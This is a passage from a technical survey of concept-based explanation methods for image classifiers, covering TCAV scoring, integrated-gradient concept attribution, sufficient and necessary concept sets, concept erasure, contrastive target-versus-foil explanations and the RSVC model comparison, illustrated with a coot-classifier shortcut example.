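Wenkmann and Garreau showed that the variance of the concept vector falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random photographs. They proved this for several ways of fitting the vector and confirmed it on images, tables and text. But in most of their settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as $N$ grew. They attribute this mainly to photographs whose sensitivity is almost exactly zero, since even a tiny error in the vector can flip the sensitivity's sign. For a fixed supply of random photographs, they recommend splitting it into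 several modest batches, computing a score from each, and averaging the scores.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) argues against splitting the images into batches, because smaller batches give noisier vectors and noise pulls the average score towards 0.5. Suppose a photograph's sensitivity is two standard errors above zero with all the group's images in one batch. Under the paper's model, which assumes normally distributed errors, the sign comes out positive 98% of the time. If the group is split into sixteen batches, the sensitivity is only half a standard error above zero in each, and the sign comes out positive 69% of the time.

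They would rather train one vector on everything and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_\kappa = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa \, \frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of photographs, $S_i$ is the sensitivity of photograph $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of that sensitivity across possible concept vectors. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ controls how steep the rise is. If $\kappa = 1$ and $\tau_i = 0.4$ for all four coots, photograph C counts as 0.69 with the first vector and 0.31 with the second, instead of 1 and 0. The class score then falls from 0.67 to 0.58, instead of from 0.75 to 0.5. With another choice of $\kappa$, the score has the same average as in the split-batch method, and its variance is no higher and typically about a third lower.

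This looks like the better procedure, provided the new score isn't read as the size of an effect. With $\kappa = 1$, each term is the probability that the sensitivity is positive. $\tau_i$ shrinks as the number of images in the group grows, so even a negligible sensitivity gives a term near 0 or 1.

Both versions measure the effect of a tiny change, which may differ a lot from the effect of removing a whole lake from a photograph. They also don't account for how much water a photograph contains, so a coot on a lawn can count as evidence that the prediction depends on water. Rahman and colleagues point out that when concepts occur together, TCAV can report one in place of another. They trained 16 classifiers to detect known features of skin lesions. TCAV identified the right feature for 11 of them, while a test that edited the images did so for all 16.

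### Dividing the logit among the concepts

Attribution takes into account how much of the concept is present. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) observes that heatmap methods for scoring pixels can score concepts just as well, by varying the concept coefficients instead of the pixels. Integrated gradients, one of the methods it adapts, is convenient because its scores are signed and additive.

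Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, use it to explain the margin between two classes, but the calculation for a single logit has the same form. Let $u$ be the photograph's concept coefficients and $u'$ a baseline, another list of coefficients to compare it with. Let $\hat z_c(u)$ be the logit that the head computes from activations rebuilt out of the concepts. The attribution to concept $i$ is

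$$I_i = (u_i - u'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat z_c\big(u' + t(u - u')\big)}{\partial u_i} \, dt$$

As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the coefficients move in a straight line from the baseline's values to the photograph's. The integral averages how fast the logit rises with concept $i$ along this line. Multiplying this average by the total change in the concept's coefficient gives the concept's share. The shares of all the concepts add up to $\hat z_c(u) - \hat z_c(u')$, the difference between the photograph's rebuilt logit and the baseline's.

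Sensitivity and integrated gradients can give different results when a concept's effect levels off. Suppose the coot logit rises by 2 as the water coefficient goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, and a photograph has a coefficient of 3. A small change at 3 has no effect on the logit, so the sensitivity is zero. Integrated gradients accumulates the gradient along the path from 0 to 3, which includes the early rise, so it attributes 2 to water.

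Visser and colleagues set every baseline coefficient to zero to represent the absence of all concepts. If the head is linear, the shares are then the simple products from earlier, 1 for the white bill and 4.5 for the water. If the baseline is instead an average coot photograph, with the same coefficient for the bill but 2.5 for water instead of 3, the bill's share becomes zero and the water's becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. These shares explain how the photograph differs from an ordinary coot, while those from the zero baseline explain the whole rebuilt logit. Both are valid, but a reader must know the baseline to interpret them. A real photograph is also unlikely to have a coefficient of zero for every concept, so the path from a zero baseline may begin in a region where training never constrained the network's output.

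*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* also finds that integrated gradients is one of several optimal ways to score concepts at the last layer before the output. With a linear head and a zero baseline, for instance, it gives the same score as setting a concept's coefficient to zero and measuring how far the logit falls. CRAFT, which finds concepts by factorising activations, uses a variance-based score instead. That score is never negative, so it can't distinguish a concept that supports the class from one that counts against it.

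Visser and colleagues describe a whole class by averaging the shares over its photographs, once with their signs and once without. The group would want both averages because positive and negative shares can cancel. If water adds 3 to the coot logit in half the photographs and subtracts 3 in the rest, the signed average is zero and the unsigned average is 3.

The shares leave out any part of the activations that the concepts fail to rebuild, so Visser and colleagues are cautious about the exact sizes of their scores. When they altered the original activations directly, however, the ranking and direction of the concepts held up.

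A more serious gap appears when concepts interact. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "ship" whenever the ship logit is above 2, and one picture has a coefficient of 1 for "harbour" and 1 for "deck". In one version of the classifier, either concept alone is enough:

$$\hat z = 4 \min(u_{\text{harbour}} + u_{\text{deck}},\ 1)$$

In another, the classifier needs both:

$$\hat z = 4 \max(u_{\text{harbour}} + u_{\text{deck}} - 1,\ 0)$$

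Both classifiers give a logit of 4, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline attributes 2 to each concept in both. Yet erasing the harbour leaves the first classifier's logit at 4 and reduces the second's to 0. Finding out which concepts a prediction needs therefore requires erasing them, sometimes several at once.

### Sufficient and necessary sets

Canizales and colleagues erase a set of concepts from an image's activations, using their linear maps to and from CLIP's space, and then run the head to see whether the prediction changes.

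They look for two kinds of set. A set of concepts is sufficient if keeping it preserves the prediction, whichever of the other concepts they erase. It is a minimal sufficient set, or abductive explanation, if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. A minimal necessary set, or contrastive explanation, is a set whose erasure changes the prediction although all the other concepts remain, and which contains no smaller set that would do the same. The two ship classifiers give opposite results:

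| Concepts kept | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour and deck | ship | ship |
| Harbour only | ship | another class |
| Deck only | ship | another class |
| Neither | another class | another class |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {harbour}; {deck} | {harbour, deck} |
| Minimal necessary sets | {harbour, deck} | {harbour}; {deck} |

An auditor who erased one concept at a time from the first classifier would wrongly conclude that neither matters. The group could make the same mistake with coots if its classifier accepts either a white bill or open water. "Necessary" is also slightly misleading for the pair in the first column, because the prediction changes only when both the harbour and the deck are erased.

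Checking sufficiency exactly is infeasible for a long list of concepts. With 300 concepts and a candidate set of ten, the other 290 can be present or erased in $2^{290}$ combinations. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that if its prediction is unchanged after some erasures, restoring an erased concept never changes it. One check is then enough. They erase every concept outside the candidate set, and if the prediction stays the same, it would also stay the same if only some of those concepts were erased.

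The assumption can fail because restoring another concept can change the prediction. For example, the harbour alone might keep the answer at "ship", but restoring the "wheel" concept as well might change it to "truck". To measure how often this happens, the researchers took the 50 most widely applicable sufficient sets for each group of images and added ten random concepts to each set, one at a time. The prediction stayed the same in 99% of the checks for lakes that one model mistook for pastures, but in only 72% for correctly classified cars and 53% for rivers mistaken for annual crops. In the worst cases, many of the sets do not meet the researchers' own definition of sufficient.

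The simple check is better justified for necessary sets. Canizales and colleagues prove that it identifies them correctly even if the head is not monotonic. However, the proof requires that no smaller set inside the candidate works, and two of their search procedures shrink a candidate by removing one concept at a time. Without monotonicity, these procedures can stop too early and leave a set larger than it needs to be.

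### Three ways to erase a concept

Ideally, erasing a concept would set its coefficient to zero and leave the others unchanged. This is difficult because concept vectors overlap. Suppose "sea" is the direction (1, 0), "boat" is (0.6, 0.8), and an image has activations (3, 4). The dot products are 3 for sea and 5 for boat. Subtracting the sea component, (3, 0), leaves (0, 4), and the boat dot product falls to 3.2.

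Canizales and colleagues propose a method called Ortho that holds the other values fixed. It finds the activations $r$ closest to the original $a$ that have the required dot products:

$$r = a - V G^{+} (V^\top a - t), \qquad G = V^\top V$$

The columns of $V$ are the concept vectors, $G^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $G$ (the ordinary inverse when one exists), and $t$ lists the target values, with zeros for the erased concepts. In the example, $t = (0, 5)$ and the result is (0, 6.25), where sea is 0 and boat is still 5. But to keep boat at 5, Ortho had to raise the second activation from 4 to 6.25. The more the concepts overlap, the more it has to change the activations, possibly resulting in activations that no real image would produce.

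SpLiCE, an earlier method, approximates the activations as a sum of a few concept vectors with non-negative weights, sets the erased concept's weight to zero, and adds up the rest. The approximation loses information, which often changed the VGG19 networks' predictions even when no concept was erased, so the researchers dropped SpLiCE for those models.

LEACE, the third method, learns from examples labelled as having or lacking the concept. It changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting the concept. This guarantee applies only to linear classifiers and depends on the labels. LEACE also requires a separate calculation for each combination of concepts, which makes long searches very slow.

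### Searching for the sets

A list of 150 concepts has $2^{150}$ subsets, so the researchers tried three ways of searching only some of them. NaiveEnum tests sets of one or two concepts, smallest first, and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found. It is predictable, but it misses every explanation with three or more concepts.

XpEnum uses a link between the two kinds of explanation: every sufficient set must share at least one concept with every necessary set. Otherwise, one could erase the whole necessary set while keeping the sufficient one, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. For the ship classifier that accepts either concept, with "cloud" added as an irrelevant third, the search goes like this:

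1. Keep nothing. The answer changes, so erasing all three concepts is enough to change it. Shrinking that set gives the necessary set {harbour, deck}.
2. Pick a smallest set that overlaps with {harbour, deck}, such as {harbour}. Keeping it alone preserves "ship", so it is sufficient.
3. Pick another set that overlaps with {harbour, deck} but does not contain {harbour}. This gives {deck}, which is also sufficient.
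4. No further candidates exist, so the search is complete.

With real vocabularies XpEnum rarely gets that far, and the researchers stopped it after 250 rounds per image. XpSatEnum then tests each explanation that XpEnum found for any image in the group on all the other images, shrinking it where possible. This favours explanations that many images share.

Canizales and colleagues describe a behaviour, such as correctly classifying cars, by counting how many of its images each explanation applies to. They record the sign of each concept's coefficient, which can be negative when the activations point away from the concept. For one model, "flight" with a negative sign was sufficient by itself for 88% of the correctly classified cars, which makes sense because the alternatives included planes and birds.

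### What the searches found

The experiments covered five models: CLIP used directly as a classifier, two ResNet18 networks and two VGG19 networks. The images came from RIVAL10, which has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which contains satellite images of ten types of land. The vocabularies contained 150 concepts for CLIP, 200 for VGG19 and 300 for ResNet18.

They first tested whether the explanations generalise by splitting the images of a behaviour at random into two halves and comparing the most frequent explanations in each, up to the top five. The lists mostly agreed, which would be very unlikely by chance with thousands of possible explanations. This is good evidence that the results are stable, but both halves used the same concept vectors and the same erasure, so any errors in those would affect both lists in the same way.

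In each of the four behaviours reported in most detail, at least one erasure method produced five or fewer explanations that together covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more images than longer ones. For example, "taxi" alone was sufficient for 86% of the correctly classified cars. Each explanation covered a much smaller share of the images when several behaviours were mixed, so the explanations seem specific to the behaviour they came from.

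Here, "every image" means every image for which erasing the entire vocabulary changed the prediction. The count therefore excludes images that the model recognises by something outside the vocabulary. For CLIP on RIVAL10, the researchers chose the vocabulary size so that erasing the whole vocabulary changed the prediction for at least 75% of the images under each erasure method.

They also checked whether the models relied on irrelevant concepts, using the language model Gemini 3 Pro to sort the vocabulary into relevant and irrelevant concepts for each behaviour. More explanations were plausible than implausible, but a substantial share mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. One explanation for "ship" combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". For one VGG19 network, the concept "modest" was sufficient for 96% of the correctly classified images of annual crops, and "jacket" for 88%.

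VGG19 had the least plausible explanations, including one in which it recognises farmland by the concept "modest". The researchers suspect the linear map, which has to compress 4,096 activations into CLIP's 512 dimensions. If they are right, the vector labelled "modest" represents something else in VGG19, and the strange explanation comes from the wrong label. An audit like this can't easily tell whether a model has bad reasons for its predictions or the concepts are mislabelled.

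Relevance is also the wrong test for the coots, because a shortcut can pass it. The instructions to Gemini defined a concept as relevant if its presence gives useful information about the class, and gave "wet" as an example for ships. Open water gives useful information about coots, which is why a classifier might use it as a shortcut. The group would have to decide for itself which concepts the classifier should use.

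### How much depends on the method

The number of explanations varied enormously with the erasure method and the search. These are the averages per image for the cars that one ResNet18 classified correctly:

| Search | Sufficient: Ortho | Sufficient: SpLiCE | Sufficient: LEACE | Necessary: Ortho | Necessary: SpLiCE | Necessary: LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpEnum | 42.5 | 31.6 | none found | 8.0 | 16.4 | 3.0 |
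| XpSatEnum | 547.7 | 91.6 | none found | 1,601.7 | 56.2 | 167.3 |
| NaiveEnum | 216.2 | 0.0 | none found | 3.5 | 10.4 | 258.6 |

For the same images and model, the average number of necessary sets ranges from 3 to about 1,600. Some of this variation comes from the search budget. The searches found no sufficient sets with LEACE because XpEnum ran out of time and NaiveEnum stops at two concepts. Explanations may therefore exist that the searches missed, and the number found is a poor measure of how complicated the model is.

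The differences between erasure methods are more worrying. Erasing "civic", presumably the Honda, changed the prediction for 88% of these cars with LEACE and 47% with SpLiCE. With Ortho, the most common necessary set had six concepts, none of them "civic", and covered only 19% of the cars. A group that used only one method could report almost any of these concepts as the one its model depends on.

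The conservation group already suspects a specific shortcut, so it doesn't need to search thousands of sets. It can erase open water, the white bill, and then both, using all three erasure methods, and check whether the results agree. The moorhens that the classifier mistakes for coots are a good place to start. If erasing the water corrects most of those mistakes under every method, that would be strong evidence of the shortcut.

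### Did the erasure remove the right thing?

Even if the methods agreed, they might not have fully erased water, or they might have erased other concepts too. Canizales and colleagues checked for these problems using separate concept detectors trained on labelled images. In pictures with wheels and no ears, the average reading for wheels was 0.92. It fell to 0.79 after the researchers erased "wheels" in CLIP's space and mapped the activations back, and to 0.84 when they erased "ears" instead. Erasing "ears" therefore lowered the reading for wheels more than half as much as erasing "wheels" did.

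Part of the drop probably comes from mapping the activations into CLIP's space and back, which changes them even when nothing is erased. For VGG19, this mapping alone raised the reading for "wings" from 0.003 to 0.33 in one set of images. The researchers consider their checks passed because the erased concept got weaker and the other concept changed less. But a concept that keeps most of its strength has hardly been erased, and a change in the prediction could come from damage to neighbouring concepts.

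One VGG19 network mistook some images of lakes for pastures. Erasing "sea" with LEACE changed the prediction for every one of these images, but so did erasing "smoke", "dust" or "comet". The predictions may have been so borderline that almost any disturbance would have changed them. A sensible control would be to erase random directions of similar size and count how often the prediction changes. If it changes nearly as often, the result for "sea" is little evidence that the predictions depended on that concept.

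Erasing a concept from the activations also differs from removing it from the scene. Canizales and colleagues used an image generator to edit concepts out of pictures, for example by replacing the sea and freight around a ship with a white background. The models still gave 96% of the edited pictures their original class, and the activations still indicated the missing concepts. They conclude that the encoder may infer the concepts from context, such as water from the presence of a ship. The "sea" vector could equally be encoding ships in part. In either case, erasure can show that the head depends on what the "open water" vector measures, but the group's classifier might still recognise a coot on a lawn.

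## Why does a model choose one class over a similar one?

A concept can matter greatly to a class and still do almost nothing to distinguish it from the most similar class. Suppose the conservation group erases dark plumage from its coot photographs, and the classifier stops predicting "coot". This partly explains why the classifier chose "coot", but it hardly explains why it chose "coot" over "moorhen", because moorhens are dark too. Without the plumage, the classifier might have switched to "gull". Since models mostly confuse similar classes, explaining the choice between coot and moorhen is often more useful.

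### Target and foil

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research by philosophers and psychologists on how people explain things to each other. According to much of this research, people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event the fact and the alternative the foil. For a classifier, the target class is the class it chose, and the foil class is the alternative.

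Miller imagines a program that identifies arthropods. If someone asks why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", six legs is a good answer, because spiders have eight. Six legs doesn't explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "fly", because flies also have six. In another of Miller's examples, Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. This explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, because the heat was a reason to do either. Similarly, dark plumage doesn't explain why a model chose "coot" rather than "moorhen", because both birds have it.

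Not every audit needs a foil. The group doesn't need one, for example, to find out everything that its coot predictions depend on. The term "contrastive" can be confusing because Canizales and colleagues use it for their minimal necessary sets, which involve no particular foil.

### Dividing the margin among the concepts

With a linear head, the choice between two classes depends on the activations only along one direction. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) computes this direction by subtracting the foil's weights from the target's, $w_a - w_b$. Any part of the activations perpendicular to this direction changes both logits equally, so it cannot favour either class.

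Researchers removed gender from the activations of a language model that predicts a person's profession from a short biography, then measured how far the model's preference shifted within each pair of professions. The shift was largest for paralegals and attorneys, where removing gender lowered the paralegals' share of the two professions' combined probability by 0.80 out of a possible 1. In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. The gap is also wide between nurses (9%) and physicians (47%), but the shift for that pair was only 0.08. An auditor could not have predicted this difference from the gender statistics alone.

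Visser and colleagues do something similar with concepts discovered in images, and call their measure contrastive concept importance. They start from the logit margin between target class $a$ and foil class $b$:

$$M_{a,b} = z_a - z_b$$

The margin $M_{a,b}$ is positive when the model scores the target above the foil, and the target's probability divided by the foil's is $e^{M_{a,b}}$. Integrated gradients then divide the margin of the rebuilt activations among the concepts, just as for a single logit, giving concept $i$ a share $C_i$. Concept $i$ favours the target over the foil if $C_i$ is positive, and the foil if $C_i$ is negative, even if the concept raises the target's logit.

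Because the margin is a difference, each score splits into two parts:

$$C_i = P_i + Q_i$$

$P_i$ is the concept's effect on the target logit, and $Q_i$ is its effect on the foil logit with the sign reversed. Suppose dark plumage adds 2.0 to the coot logit and 1.8 to the moorhen logit. Then $P_i = 2.0$, $Q_i = -1.8$, and the concept contributes only 0.2 to the margin. Here are some invented figures for a whole photograph, ignoring the heads' fixed offsets:

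| Concept | Effect on coot logit | Effect on moorhen logit | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark plumage | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Open water | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| White bill | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reeds | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Dark plumage is the most important concept for the "coot" logit and the least important for the margin over "moorhen". If "gull" has a logit of 2.5, erasing the plumage lowers the "coot" logit to 2.0 and the classifier switches to "gull". The classifier therefore relies on plumage to choose "coot" over "gull", and on water and the bill to choose "coot" over "moorhen". Water contributes more to the margin than the bill does, so the group still has its shortcut.

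The split into $P_i$ and $Q_i$ is less reliable than the total. If we add the same list of numbers to every class's weights, all the logits for a photograph shift equally, so the margin and every probability stay the same. But the shift could change plumage's effects from 2.0 and 1.8 to 0.2 and 0.0, making the concept look like evidence for coots alone.

### Beagles, foxhounds and ridgebacks

Visser and colleagues tried the method on a version of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using a dictionary of ten concepts for each target class. Beagles and English foxhounds are among the pairs this network confuses more often. Concept 9 in the beagle dictionary matters a good deal to the beagle logit but much less to the choice between the two breeds. Concept 2 has a strongly negative score, which means it favours "foxhound". A reader who saw only ordinary importance scores might have taken it as evidence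 for "beagle".

Splitting the scores showed that several of the important concepts raised both logits a lot, so their effects partly cancelled. But for the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often, several of the same ten concepts raised the beagle logit while barely raising the ridgeback logit, or even lowering it slightly.

Visser and colleagues suggest that the network has fewer ways to tell a beagle from a foxhound, which may help explain the confusion. This is partly arithmetic. Apart from the baseline, the scores add up to the rebuilt margin, so a pair with a small margin must have scores that are small or cancel out. But the split also shows that the network has plenty of evidence that fits both breeds, rather than little evidence for either. *Identifying Confusion Trends in Concept-based XAI for Multi-Label Classification* (2026) similarly reports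 that concepts drawn from labels that a model confuses tend to capture features that several classes share.

### Does removing the concepts change the choice?

If the scores are right, removing a concept with a positive score should move the margin towards the foil, and removing one with a negative score should move it towards the target. With a linear head, a test on rebuilt activations can hardly fail, because the scores already equal the effect of setting each coefficient to zero. Visser and colleagues therefore also removed concepts from the original activations, by subtracting the part that lies along the concept vector:

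$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat v_i)\,\hat v_i$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the concept vector scaled to length 1. This is a more demanding test, because the concept vectors overlap and the original activations contain things that the dictionary leaves out.

They ran it on 202 of nearly 500,000 possible pairs of ImageNet classes, removing the two top-ranked concepts each time. This moved the margin further in the predicted direction than removing random concepts did. The ranking also did better than ordinary class importance, especially for concepts that favour the foil. That makes sense, because a concept that favours beagles over foxhounds will often be important for beagles, but ordinary importance doesn't show that a concept favours foxhounds.

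Score sizes are even less reliable here than for a single logit, because subtracting two similar numbers leaves a small difference, and the error from rebuilding the activations can be large relative to it. Suppose dark plumage adds 1.8 to the moorhen logit and 1.7 to the coot logit, but the dictionary overstates the coot effect as 2.0. The concept then appears to favour coots by 0.2 when it actually favours moorhens by 0.1. Concepts that strongly affect both classes are most prone to this error, and the beagle results suggest that easily confused classes have many such concepts.

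Another test asked whether the top concepts separate the two named classes or mostly mark a broader group, such as dogs. ImageNet's classes belong to a tree of categories, in which a beagle is a dog, a carnivore, a mammal and so on. For each of 12 target classes, Visser and colleagues chose foils progressively further away in the tree. They again changed the top two concepts and computed

$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fine}}}{\Delta_{\text{fine}} + \Delta_{\text{group}}}$$

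where $\Delta_{\text{fine}}$ is the size of the change in the margin between target and foil, and $\Delta_{\text{group}}$ is the size of the change in the model's preference for the whole group over everything outside it. If the beagle–foxhound margin changes by 1 and the preference for dogs over all other classes changes by 3, the score is 0.25. A score of 0.5 means the two changes are equal.

For beagles against foxhounds, scores were lower when the group was close, such as dogs or carnivores. The concepts that mattered most to the choice between the breeds also carried much of the evidence that the animal was a dog at all. Across the target classes, scores tended to rise with broader groups and more distant foils. Visser and colleagues take this as evidence that their method captures meaningful behaviour, which is reasonable. Some of the rise is unsurprising, since looking like a dog distinguishes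 a beagle from a distant foil such as a teapot. The pattern also means that the explanations are least specific for very similar classes, where people most need them.

### What a dictionary from one class leaves out

Visser and colleagues built each dictionary from the target class alone. A coot dictionary may have no concept for a red bill, because coots don't have one. The explanation then can't include the missing red bill as evidence against "moorhen", even if it was the main reason. If the group asks why a moorhen and not a coot, it will use a moorhen dictionary and may get different concepts instead of the same list with the signs reversed. The formula works with any dictionary, and Visser and colleagues suggest trying one that all classes share.

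In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) give an example of what a shared dictionary can add. They put a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier, so that later layers depend only on its concepts, and designed the network so that the concepts' contributions add up exactly to each logit. The network mistook one basketball photograph for volleyball. Concepts for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs contributed to both logits, while two others each contributed to only one. When they applied CRAFT to the same confusion in a ResNet-50, the basketball and volleyball dictionaries each contained a floor-like concept, but the explanation did not connect the two.

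This example is a single photograph. The researchers give each contribution as a percentage of the positive contributions to its own logit, so subtracting the percentages doesn't give the margin. Getting exact sums also requires inserting the autoencoder, which changes the network. Accuracy fell by less than 3%, but the explanation applies to the altered classifier, not the original.

Leaving out the concepts that the two classes share is not a good substitute. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) pairs a picture of a teapot with the most similar picture of a vase and lists the concepts that appear in only one of them. But a concept in both pictures can still favour one class, as reeds do in the table above. A listed concept may also just reflect an incidental difference between the two pictures. The paper evaluates only the length of the lists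 and how stable that length is, so it does not show whether the listed concepts affect the choice.

### Building a class out of four crops

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) tested their explanations of why a ResNet-50 predicts each ImageNet class by building new images from them. For each class, they used the explanation to pick four image crops that the network did not assign to that class, then combined the crops into one image. The network assigned the combined image to the intended class for 911 of the 1,000 classes.

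This result is impressive because the intended class had to score higher than 999 others, including the most similar ones. It shows that the explanations usually identify features that are together enough to produce the prediction. But a collage can't show that the network needs those features in ordinary photographs, or that they are part of what defines the class. For example, four crops full of open water might also produce "coot", even though water isn't part of the bird.

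Four crops in which the right class narrowly loses may also be enough to produce this result. A ResNet-50 averages its last activations over the whole image before the linear head, so the logits for a collage should be roughly the average of the logits for its crops. Suppose "basketball" has a logit of 6 in all four crops, and in each crop a different class has a logit of 8. If each of those other classes has a logit of only 2 in the remaining three crops, its average is 3.5, well below the 6 for "basketball", and the model classifies the collage as "basketball". Herdt and Otero Baguer report no comparison with random crops. Random crops would rarely produce the right class out of a thousand, so a more informative comparison would use crops chosen only because the class had a high logit.

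Some of the failures resemble the beagle problem. The network classified the crops chosen for "gazelle" as an impala, and those for "Malamute" as a husky. An explanation of a single class can evidently select features that fit a similar class even better.

Herdt and Otero Baguer use a linear classifier to compare two classes directly. The classifier finds a direction that separates the two classes' activations, but the network's own head may separate them along a different one. If the group used this method to find a direction between coots and moorhens, it would still have to move the activations along that direction and check whether the prediction changed.

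## How can two models be compared concept by concept?

The conservation group has two classifiers that both recognise coots, and it wants to know whether they use the same concepts. One approach is to name every neuron (a unit that computes one of the activations) in both networks and compare the names. Li, Jeong and colleagues (2024) built a visual tool for this, called *CAN*. It uses CLIP to score how well each word in a long list fits each image in a probe set, and assigns a word to a neuron if the neuron responds strongly to the images that fit the word. The words form a tree, so a user can compare the share of neurons in each network that respond to "animal", then to "dog", then to a single breed.

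Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet's artificial objects and another on its natural ones. Both networks had neurons for underwater scenes, but the words for those neurons included "snorkel" and "oxygen mask" in the first network and "anemone fish" and "sea slug" in the second. These names make the difference easy to read, but their quality depends on CLIP. Some neurons that responded to dogs got names such as Tyson and Bailey, probably because CLIP's training data included captioned photographs of pets. The tool also doesn't test whether the networks' predictions depend on any of these neurons.

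### Predicting one model's concepts from the other

Kondapaneni and colleagues put off naming anything until the end. Their method is called Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts, or RSVC. It finds concepts in one network, then tests whether the other network's activations can predict them:

1. Choose a class and collect the images that each network assigns to it. Cut each image into 16 patches and factorise each network's activations separately, as in CRAFT, to get ten concepts per network.
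2. Pool the two sets of images and run all the patches through both networks. Keep each network's concept vectors fixed and compute its coefficients again on the pooled patches.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the second network's coefficients from the first network's activations, and another in the opposite direction.
4. On new images, measure the correlation between the predicted and the real coefficients of each concept.

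The pooling is necessary because the networks may disagree about which photographs show coots, and coefficients are comparable only across the same patches. Step 3 computes

$$U_{1\to2} = A_1 B_{1\to2}, \qquad U_{2\to1} = A_2 B_{2\to1}$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ hold the two networks' activations, with one row per patch. $B_{1\to2}$ is a table of regression weights, chosen to bring $U_{1\to2}$ close to the second network's real coefficients, $U_2$. Likewise, $B_{2\to1}$ brings $U_{2\to1}$ close to $U_1$. In each direction, the weights minimise

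$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert AB - U \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B \rVert_1$$

Here $n$ is the number of patches, and $\lVert B \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty sets many weights to zero, so each prediction uses fewer neurons. It also limits overfitting, which is a danger because a class may supply as few as 80 patches for the regression, while the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations.

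The regression usually gives higher scores than correlating the two networks' concepts directly, because it can combine several activations. For example, one network's dictionary might have a single concept for a dog's ears and snout, while the other's has a separate concept for each. No pair of concepts would match well, even though both networks contain the same information. Direct correlation is simpler, and Kondapaneni and colleagues use it when they need a quick comparison of many layers.

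The researchers also predict each network's concepts from its own activations. These scores are much higher than those between networks but not perfect, and for some transformers even important concepts are hard to predict this way. The group would need this baseline to interpret its results. A score of 0.6 for predicting the first classifier's bill concept from the second classifier's activations would be poor if the first classifier's own activations score 0.95, but good if they score 0.65.

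Comparing two ResNets on all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about 20 hours on one graphics card, or roughly 70 seconds per class, so computing time is not an obstacle for a handful of bird species.

### A score from four patches

Suppose the first classifier has a concept that looks like "white bill", and the group predicts its coefficients from the second classifier's activations. Here are invented results for four patches:

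| Patch | Real coefficient | Predicted coefficient | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a white bill | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| White bill in shade | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Distant coot | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sunlit ripples | 0 | 4 | +4 |

The similarity score is the Pearson correlation between the two columns of coefficients:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)(\hat u_i - \bar{\hat u})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat u_i - \bar{\hat u})^2}}$$

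where $u_i$ is the real coefficient for patch $i$, $\hat u_i$ is the predicted one, and the bars denote averages. Both averages are 3. The real coefficients differ from their average by 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the predicted ones by 3, −3, −1 and 1. Multiplying these pairs gives 9, −3, 1 and −3, which add up to 4. The squared differences add up to 20 in each column, so $r = 4/20 = 0.2$. Predictions of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would have scored a perfect 1, because correlation ignores the overall scale.

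The usual way to display a concept is a collage of the patches with the highest coefficients. In this example, the close-up of the bill comes first in both columns, so a collage of one patch would look the same for both classifiers. Real collages can also look the same for different concepts. The regression minimises squared error, which gives disproportionate weight to large errors, so it tends to fit the patches with the largest coefficients at the expense of the rest. Two concepts can then share their top ten patches but have almost nothing in common below that.

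Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore add two more collages. One shows the patches whose coefficients the regression underestimates most, and the other shows those it overestimates most. They leave out the concept's top ten patches and allow only one patch per photograph. In this example, the extra collages would contain the shaded bill and the sunlit ripples, which suggests that the second classifier's activations track brightness rather than bills.

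Top patches also reveal little about concepts that a neuron encodes by their absence, meaning that its activation falls when the concept appears. *What is Missing?* (2026) pasted small patches into a corner of images that strongly activated a neuron. The neuron's top patches lowered its activation no more than random patches did, so they don't show what suppresses it. If grass suppressed the first classifier's coot concept, for example, few viewers would notice that the top patches contained no grass. The overestimated patches might reveal the suppression, provided that grass doesn't also suppress the concept in the second classifier.

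### A pink square on a sea duck

The pink-square experiment tested whether RSVC finds a difference that the researchers had introduced deliberately. The square measured 20 by 20 pixels and appeared at a random position. The first network could use it to recognise common eiders. In the second network's training data, the square appeared equally often in every class, so it didn't help distinguish between them.

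Every eider photograph in the test had a square added to it. The method can still separate the square from the eider because it works on patches, and only some of the patches from each photograph contain the square.

The second network's similarity score was about zero for the pink-square concept but very high for the plumage and water concepts. The extra collages show that the regression could not tell pink squares from background. It underestimated patches that contained pink squares and overestimated patches that showed background.

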